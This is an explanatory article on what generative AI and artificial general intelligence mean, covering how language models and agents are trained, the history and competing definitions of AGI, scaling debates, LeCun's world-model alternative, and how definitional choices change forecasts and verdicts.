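# From generative AI to artificial general intelligence: what the terms mean and how forecasts depend on them

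## What generative AI and artificial general intelligence mean

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) produces new content, such as text, images, sound, video or program code, based on patterns in its training material. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and programs that turn written descriptions into pictures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. Computer scientists have pursued AGI since the 1950s but still have no agreed test for whether a system has reached it, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional society IEEE.

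People have come to conflate the two terms because companies that sell generative AI are also trying to build AGI. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was close when it released its model Astra on September 3, 2026. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser described how much the term's meaning had shifted by then: AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while current systems still lack essential faculties by others.

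### How a generative model works

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the function does well on a set of examples. A spam filter models a label given the data: it takes an email and outputs the probability that the email is junk. A generative model trained on emails models the distribution of the emails themselves, including which words follow which, how a complaint opens, and where the total appears in an invoice. A program can then draw a new email from that distribution, which is called sampling.

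Language models do this with text, which software first cuts into tokens: short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks. For any stretch of text the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

During training, the software takes a real passage and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one in four and 0.69 if it was one in two. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. This is called self-supervision, a term that also appears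 in European law.

To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back in and picks again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. Because chance plays a part, the same request can get different answers, which matters for testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, warn that repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results, above all on complex tasks with many steps. Many image generators also learn a distribution and sample from it, but they start from random noise and remove it bit by bit, having learned to undo noise that engineers added to real pictures.

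Predicting the next token well across all the text on the internet takes grammar and, as Musser notes, considerable knowledge of the world. For example, to put a high probability on the right number after "At the top of Everest, water boils at about", a model needs either the fact itself or something that functions like knowledge of how boiling depends on air pressure.

### From text generator to agent

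Suppose an office manager asks an AI model to find out which of three suppliers raised its price most last year and to draft a letter asking that supplier for a discount. The response depends on how much developers have done to the model since its first training.

The first stage, described above, is pre-training. A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text in a likely way. It might write a letter, but it might just as well add a fourth and fifth office task, as if the request came from a page of exercises, because the training data includes pages like that.

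In the next step, fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller collection of conversations in which a good reply follows each request. The mathematics is the same, but the new examples make an answer the most likely continuation of a request. The manager now gets a polite letter, though any prices in it are invented because the company's invoices were never in the training data.

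In reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts instead of imitating finished examples. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from people who compare answers, usually through a second model trained to predict their preferences. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. If the scoring penalises made-up figures, the model will more often reply with a request for the invoices.

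Suppose the manager now pastes in the prices. Supplier A went from 40 to 46, supplier B from 200 to 212, and supplier C from 12 to 15. B has the largest rise in money, but C has the largest in proportion, at 25% against 15% for A and 6% for B. A model that must name a supplier immediately can easily get this wrong. Newer models generate intermediate text before the answer, which developers call reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made this effective. Once the model has written out the three percentages, every later token can depend on them, including the token that names the supplier.

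With tool use, the manager no longer has to find the prices. Developers train the model to output commands in a fixed format. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises each command, runs it and adds the result to the text, which the model uses to predict its next tokens. One command searches the mail for invoices, another opens a spreadsheet, and another saves the draft letter. A model that runs in such a loop, taking many steps towards a goal without a human prompt for each, is called an agent. It still predicts one token at a time, but some of those tokens trigger actions outside the conversation.

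This makes it harder to say what people are judging when they call an AI capable. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because companies often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not separate cleanly. They acknowledge the drawback that the intelligence a tester attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

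### Narrow, general-purpose, general, superintelligent

Narrow AI does one kind of task and cannot apply what it has learned to another. IEEE gives translating, predicting protein structures and playing games as examples. A narrow system can be far better than any human at its task.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3, point 63, as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, and it expressly includes models trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. It excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act uses a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a product built on such a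 model.

The Act sets a low bar for significant generality. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, treat a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data (DATUREX, *Recital 98*, 2024). They give large generative models as the typical example (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 99*). The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a working test from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. Under this test, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetical operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions for large models that lack generality and small models that have it.

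A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters would then pass 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on some 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. It would therefore meet the test, even though it predates ChatGPT by two years.

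The legal definition also doesn't compare models with humans. A model must be able to do many things competently, but it need not do them as well as a person or do everything people can. Even the Act's stricter category, models with systemic risk, has no human benchmark. The law presumes that a model belongs there once its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the capabilities at issue are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model can therefore be general-purpose under European law, and even fall into the stricter category, while being far from AGI as defined by any comparison with humans.

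Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical level of ability above that of humans. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) traces the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass humans in all intellectual activities, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" widely known. Nautilus also reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the name of the whole field. In that usage, even a spam filter would be super intelligence, though the word keeps its earlier meaning elsewhere.

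### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. He meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in nearly every part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. An army could then expand without waiting for people. Burnell and colleagues leave out "industrial or military" when they quote his definition, which hides his reason for writing it. Gubrud also expected machines to develop through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

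Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread from a different source. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found the alternatives worse. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, already had another meaning in philosophy, and it implied that existing programs were weak, which did not fit the chess computer Deep Blue. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel dates Legg's suggestion to 2002 or so and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg,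 give 2001 and 2007. Both accounts agree that the second coinage was independent, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The two original definitions differ. The one in the book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was made. It does not mention humans, whereas Gubrud's definition depends on whether the machine can take a human's place at work. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which emphasizes economically valuable work, is closer to Gubrud's.

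### Method and ability

"Generative" describes how a system is built and what it produces, while "general" describes how much it can do. Neither implies the other, so a system can be generative, general, both, or neither.

| | Narrow ability | Broad ability, roughly human |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative** | A network trained only on photographs of faces, which outputs new faces and nothing else | An agent built on a language model that can do whatever people can do (whether any exists is in dispute) |
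| **Not generative** | A pocket calculator; a chess engine that searches through possible moves | A machine that reasons with explicit rules and a built-in model of the world, across all human tasks (hypothetical) |

The bottom right-hand cell is still empty, but much of the early thinking about AGI belongs there. Gubrud and Legg wrote about AGI years before the first large language model, and Gubrud left open whether the machines he described would copy the brain or work in some other way. IEEE still counts designs with explicit symbolic reasoning among the main lines of research.

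Everyday language blurs the distinction between generative AI and AGI a little. Any AGI would have to generate something in the ordinary sense, and Burnell and colleagues list "generation", the production of speech, text, movements or computer commands, as one of ten faculties that a general system needs. But a robot controller could have that faculty without using a generative model.

The columns are the ends of a scale. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, and he distinguishes how general an intelligence is from how intelligent it is. Musser makes the same distinction, describing pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" also grades performance and generality separately.

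A "transition" from generative AI to AGI can mean several things. Generative systems might improve until they reach the right-hand end of their row without a change of method. Or researchers might reach the right-hand column by another method, in which case generative AI would have been a detour, or a source of money and tools. Current agents already mix the rows, since a language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic is only partly generative. Some people think the transition has already happened. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", by which he meant language models that could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

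Anyone who forecasts a date for the transition has to choose among these meanings, and three forecasting terms help show which one they chose. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened or, for a group, the middle of its members' answers. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true, such as that AGI arrives before 2100. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine when a forecasting question closes and with what answer, so two questions with "AGI" in the title can close decades apart if their criteria differ.

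## Whether generative models can become general systems

The most direct route from generative AI to AGI would be for generative models to keep improving, without a change of method, until they can do what people can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe whether this can work as "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". The research organisation RAND published the report, but language models drafted most of it, so it is more useful as a summary of the positions than as evidence for either.

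The argument that generative models can get there has three premises:

1. A model can only predict text and other data very well if it learns how the world works.
2. Reinforcement learning and tools let the model act on what it has learned.
3. Measured ability has kept rising as developers add computing power, and nobody has found a point at which it must stop.

If all three premises hold, the current approach, with modest improvements, should eventually produce AGI. Critics dispute each premise. They also argue that models stop learning after training and that their errors accumulate over long tasks.

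### Does prediction teach a model about the world?

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested the first premise in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model only on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A second program could then work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. Training had produced something like a representation of the board inside the model, presumably because tracking the board helps in predicting moves.

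But a model can also predict well with an inaccurate picture of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always produced valid routes, yet the street map implied by their outputs contained streets that do not exist, and performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. The first premise therefore looks too strong. Prediction can apparently teach a model an accurate picture of the world, but it does not always do so. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had gone further in 2021, calling language models "stochastic parrots" that match patterns without comprehension. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Othello result, though Othello is much simpler than the real world.

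### Does training turn knowledge into action?

The best evidence for the second premise is the source of recent progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of improvements to techniques that developers apply after pre-training, such as using more computing power for written-out reasoning. The gains have been especially large in mathematics, software engineering and science.

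In those fields, reinforcement learning can often rely on automatic checks. A program can run tests on code thousands of times an hour, but nobody can score a school's new timetable or a difficult conversation with an employee that way. Human ratings of such work are slower and easier to game. The premise holds only if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, and the evidence for this is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image or reason about physical space.

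### Will the trend continue?

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, the penalty for poor predictions, falls with the computing power C spent on training. When neither data nor model size holds training back, the relation is roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Optimists point out that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude. Critics point out that each further fall of 11% takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey of the research, calls this diminishing returns, and *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agents, calls it a bottleneck. Both sides describe the curve correctly but disagree about whether someone will keep paying for more computing power and whether the next 11% is worth having.

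The formula cannot settle the second point because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Learning to get the decisive figure in a calculation right may barely lower a model's average loss, perhaps only as much as getting slightly better at predicting commas.

Direct tests of ability show large gains. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, on which scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. On Humanity's Last Exam, a later and harder test, scores rose from about 8% to 37%. These gains may overstate ability, because test questions leak into training data and developers train towards well-known tests. Sarma and colleagues also note that extrapolating a trend assumes it will continue, so it cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current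 pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

### LeCun's case for a different method

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of trying to build general systems from generative models. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are useful and have a market but will not lead to human-level intelligence.

Yann LeCun argues that to act sensibly, a system has to predict what its actions will do. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarises an April 2026 lecture in which he said that almost none of today's agents can do this. He wants a world model, which he defines as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A planner can then try many actions in the model and pick the sequence whose predicted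 outcome is closest to the goal. He thinks that text alone is too poor a source for such a model and that it must learn from video, audio and other sensor data.

LeCun also rejects generation as the way to learn from video. A generative model that predicts the next second of a street scene has to produce every leaf and every reflection, most of which nobody could predict. His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers s(x), and the later scene y into s(y). Another network, the predictor, takes s(x) and, in versions built for planning, an action a. Training reduces the distance

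‖ predictor(s(x), a) − s(y) ‖

The encoder can leave out the leaves. It could also bring the distance to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, so designers have to add safeguards against that. The system is not generative AI because it never produces a picture.

There is some evidence that the design works. The language blog post *AMI not AGI?* points to V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta presented in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without further training in those laboratories. This is impressive given how little robot data it used, but moving objects on a table is a long way from general intelligence.

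The strongest reply to LeCun is that his definition of a world model does not exclude generative models. Pre-training text includes many computer commands followed by their results. A model that has learned to predict the result from the command has learned what some actions do. It can also write out a plan and its likely consequences before acting. In software, an agent can often make up for a poor prediction by running the program and checking the result, but a self-driving car cannot safely try a turn to see what happens.

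LeCun's case is therefore strongest for physical work. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at the 2026 RAISE Summit he called language models essentially useless for real sensor signals, and linked this to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. If AGI only has to do work at a computer, the lack of household robots is weak evidence about whether language models can achieve it. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the question because he left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. The companies that predict success for language models have a much larger commercial interest.

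### Learning after training

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. A conversation changes only the text the model is reading, and the next conversation starts without that text. A system capable of continual learning would keep acquiring knowledge and skills while people use it. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, calls this the missing piece of AGI and cites an assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues in which current systems scored essentially zero on long-term memory storage.

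Continuing to train the model on each day's work is an obvious remedy, but it tends to damage older skills because the same parameters hold everything the model has learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Developers have mostly worked around the problem with the harness. If the office manager from the earlier example tells an agent that supplier C quotes prices in dollars, the agent can save a note and read it next month, so the manager doesn't have to repeat the instruction. For many jobs this may be enough. Models also adapt to new material within a session, which helps explain the sharp rise in scores that the ARC Prize Foundation recorded during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

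Notes are a less convincing substitute for practice. After a year in the job, a human assistant can tell which of the manager's complaints are serious and which will pass, but would struggle to write down how. An agent with a thousand pages of notes is still like a new employee who has read a long briefing. A model that reads well enough might make up the difference, and developers can train some of the experience into the next version. Henning concludes that the gap makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. That follows if closing the gap requires a discovery, but much less clearly if better notes and more frequent retraining are enough.

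### Errors that add up

LeCun has long used a calculation in his talks to argue against systems that produce one token at a time. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps almost never does.

The calculation assumes that the system never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that an agent on the right track goes wrong at 1% of steps, and that an agent on the wrong track notices and recovers at 20% of steps. Over a long task, it spends 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, of its time on the right track, and this share does not keep falling as the task gets longer. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The original formula still applies to those, but with a much smaller error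 rate. At one such mistake per 10,000 steps, the agent still has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-step task without making one.

Current systems are still weak at recovering from errors, and Bengio and colleagues report that they make basic errors in longer workflows. They also report that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour by early 2026, up from under ten minutes a year before. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the length of software task at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that accumulating errors set a fixed limit on the method.

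A 50% success rate on long tasks does not show that agents are dependable. If unrepaired failures occurred at a constant rate, a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The real relation is surely more complicated, but an employer who needs 99% reliability should expect agents to handle far shorter tasks than the 16-hour figure suggests.

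### Is an agent still generative AI?

Part of the dispute is about what "generative" means. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate human text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards attempts that score well, whether or not they resemble anything in the data. A model trained both ways is still generative in the sense that it generates tokens, but it is no longer trained only to imitate. When it runs as an agent, some of the system's ability also comes from the ordinary software in its harness.

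Sarma and colleagues count tool use, retrieval and written-out reasoning as part of the optimists' programme of scaling current systems, whereas *Position* treats agentic systems as the alternative to scaling a single model. Its evidence that single models fall short is that few researchers are fully satisfied with any of them, but dissatisfaction with today's models doesn't show a limit on what single models can do. If an agent built around a language model reached AGI, both camps would say they had been right, because their disagreement is largely about what to call the agent.

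The disagreement with LeCun is about facts. He thinks agents built on language models can't predict consequences because the models can't, so putting more software around the model will not help. His own proposal is also a neural network trained by self-supervision, so citing him against "generative AI" as a whole would overstate his objection. He rejects generating data as a way to learn, but would keep much of the rest.

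### What researchers said in 2025

The most quoted evidence against the optimists is a survey by a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in yielding AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", a result also reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

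News reports often misstated the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes it as 76% of 475 researchers rejecting the scaling of large language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is a share of only those who chose the AGI theme. They probably numbered well under 475, and they may differ from the other respondents.

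The wording also allows fairly optimistic researchers to answer "unlikely". Someone who expects AGI in ten years from language models plus one good idea about memory could give that answer, because scaling alone would not have produced it. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, takes roughly this view in IBM's *Beyond big models*, where she argues for integrating different approaches as well as making models bigger. (IBM, her employer, promotes its own work on structured reasoning on the same page.) The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 many academics doubted the simplest optimistic argument, that scaling alone would produce AGI. At that time, Fortune (2025) reported, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was saying that AGI could come as early as 2026.

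The Decoder lists the obstacles that the AAAI report named. Since then, long-term planning has clearly become less of an obstacle, at least in software, where agents now work through tasks that take people hours. The lack of episodic memory, a record of particular past events, has become less serious because a harness can store and search old sessions, although the model itself still keeps no record of them. Progress in causal reasoning is harder to judge. An agent that changes one line of code and reruns the tests is performing a small causal experiment, but this is little evidence that it can reason about causes in medicine or politics, where nobody can rerun the test. Models have progressed least in continual learning and in understanding physical reality.

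Another expectation in the survey has held up less well. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and logic. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in 2025 with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, even though mathematics is the field where one would most expect explicit logic to be indispensable.

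### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who builds language models and uses agents daily, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expected AGI to take about ten years. He thought it would take that long to work through the problems with agents, which he said lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input besides text, were poor at operating a computer, and did not remember what people told them (Fortune, 2025).

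Karpathy also set a high bar for the word "agent". Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire, which is more than a model that uses tools in a loop. By Willison's looser definition, 2025 had already been the year of agents. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed with Karpathy that calling 2025 the year of agents was at least premature.

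People still quote Karpathy's figure of ten years, although it predates all the agents of 2026. Those agents have weakened his complaint about intelligence, most clearly in programming. His complaint about memory has held up better, and it matters more under his definition because few companies would keep an intern who needed a full briefing every day.

### What would count against each side

The optimists' case would be much weaker if developers used ten or a hundred times more computing power for training, including reinforcement learning, and success on new, unpublished long tasks hardly improved. This would be true even if loss fell, because their case depends on ability rising as loss falls. It would also count against them if agents that had spent a year in one job were no better at it than in their first week, despite every improvement in notes and retraining. If a JEPA system learned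 to plan in unfamiliar settings from data on which generative models of similar size had failed, LeCun would have much better evidence for his view than he has now.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a generatively trained model that controls a robot through ordinary housework in homes it has never seen, or an agent that learns an unfamiliar job from a few months of correction and keeps the skill. LeCun said at Brown that within five years we might at best be convinced that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. A system that clearly reached human-level intelligence before that period ends in April 2031 would prove him wrong about the pace, and also about the method if it were a language model.

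Neither more high exam scores nor another mistake in counting objects should change either side's view much. Both sides can also easily avoid conceding. A sceptic can say that a successful agent was no longer generative AI, while an optimist can describe almost any new neural network as an incremental improvement. For a fair bet, they would have to agree beforehand on which training methods and which parts of the harness belong to the current approach.

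## The questions a definition of AGI has to answer

A fair bet on whether generative AI will lead to AGI also needs a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived. "AI that can do what people can do" is too vague to serve as that rule, because it leaves at least eight choices open:

1. Which tasks count?
2. How many of them must the system be able to do?
3. Which people are the comparator, the group against whom testers judge the system?
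4. How reliably must it succeed?
5. How much may it cost, in money and time?
6. How much help may people give it?
7. Does it need a body?
8. Is the subject of the test a model, or a model with its harness?

### How people have made these choices

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine ways of defining AGI or something close to it. Legg and Goertzel's definition covers the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, while OpenAI's charter covers economically valuable work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, proposed five tests: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it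 could make $1 million within several months.

Specific tests like these are easier to apply than a definition based on "cognitive tasks", but they are weaker evidence of general ability. Morris and colleagues point out that a system that fails some of Marcus's tests may not be an AGI, but that passing them might not be enough. Suleyman's test has another problem, because a reckless investor can sometimes pass it by luck.

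Morris and colleagues decline to specify what percentage of tasks a system must manage to count as AGI. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since no individual person can do everything either. Ruling a system out is easier because a tester only needs to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

The same company has used two different comparison groups. In 2023 Morris and colleagues compared systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The two groups are much the same for everyday skills but very different for reading X-rays, because most people who finished secondary school would be guessing. A system could beat the median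 member of the 2026 group and still be worse than every radiologist.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building AGI, distinguishes three grades of AGI by comparing them with human performance. Weak AGI performs at the level of an average human. Partial AGI reaches expert level on most tasks but has limited autonomy. Full AGI handles roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without help.

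Comparing a system with skilled people one task at a time sets a demanding standard. A system that matched the median translator, the median accountant and the median programmer would be average in each profession, but hardly anyone has all three skills.

Marcus's definition also requires human-like reliability. Many others require only that a system "can" do a task, which might mean once in ten attempts. High reliability takes many trials to establish. To be 95% confident that a system fails at a task less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure.

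Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on its cost as well as its ability. If a definition sets no cost limit, a system that uses $5,000 of computing power on a job that a clerk does for $20 still qualifies. If the definition requires the system to be cheaper than the clerk, a fall in chip prices could turn an existing system into AGI. Speed matters too, and Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it alongside ability because a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

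Calling a system an agent does not specify how much autonomy it has. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf with Anthropic's definition of them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. An agent that chooses its own method but waits for approval before every payment fits Anthropic's definition better than OpenAI's.

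Most definitions of AGI do not require a body. Morris and colleagues think physical skills make a system more general but are not necessary for AGI. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) instead defines five stages of robot ability, from reliably doing one task, such as grasping objects, to meeting a wide range of everyday human needs. Marcus's kitchen test also requires a body.

The harness question also applies to the people an AI system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want humans and AI systems to have the same access to external tools during a test. Morris and colleagues would base tool access on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with drivers who have modern safety aids, because those are the drivers it would replace.

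### One system, different verdicts

Testers might give an agent 100 tasks. It can attempt 80 of them at a computer. The other 20, such as changing a tyre, need hands, and the agent fails them all because it has no body.

The testers begin with a lenient definition. Only computer tasks count, and the agent passes a task if it does at least as well as the median adult in half of its attempts. Cost does not matter, a person may answer the agent's questions, and the agent keeps its harness. Under this definition, the agent passes 76 of the 80 tasks. Each later row of the table changes only one of these choices. The figures are invented.

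| Definition | Tasks passed | AGI if it must do most tasks (over 50%)? | AGI if it must do nearly all (over 90%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient definition | 76 of 80 (95%) | Yes | Yes |
| Physical tasks also count | 76 of 100 (76%) | Yes | No |
| Comparator is the median person who does the task for a living | 48 of 80 (60%) | Yes | No |
| 99% of attempts must succeed | 32 of 80 (40%) | No | No |
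| Must cost less than a human worker | 56 of 80 (70%) | Yes | No |
| No human help | 44 of 80 (55%) | Yes | No |
| Model without its harness | 24 of 80 (30%) | No | No |

Two people could accept every figure in this table and still disagree about whether the agent is AGI, because they use different rows to decide. More tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

Real definitions often change several choices at once, and the table is not enough to work out the result. Suppose a definition requires the agent to match professionals without human help. It can then pass at most 44 tasks, because it passes only 44 without help even when the bar is the median adult. The number could be zero, because an agent that matches an accountant with help and a typical adult without it may still be unable to match an accountant alone.

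### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
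| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
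| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The examples are estimates by Morris and colleagues from 2023 and the start of 2024. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023 got level 1 because Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

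The name of that level, "Emerging AGI", can mislead because it implies that ChatGPT is a kind of AGI. The Google DeepMind researchers who gave ChatGPT that classification in 2023 thought that Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, best matched most earlier ideas of AGI. They also placed other people's definitions on the scale. At the Emerging level they put the claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs. They put Legg's definition at Competent and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. A forecast date for "AGI" could therefore refer to any of three levels.

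The grid is based on six principles. Whether a system counts as AGI should depend on what it can do, not how it does it, so it need not be conscious or think like a person. Breadth and performance both matter. The tasks should be cognitive, and should include "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system qualifies once it has shown it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it. The tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, even if such tests are harder to automate. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI as well as an end point.

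The grid has problems of its own. Every general system between an unskilled human and the median skilled adult counts as Emerging, and that range is so wide that a system can improve a great deal without changing level. "Levels of AGI" also applies its comparison group loosely. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model's pictures are better than most people could draw, but under the paper's own rule the comparison should be with people who can draw. Most importantly, the paper doesn't specify a set of tasks or how many a system must pass, and it acknowledges that these questions are open. It proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding new tasks.

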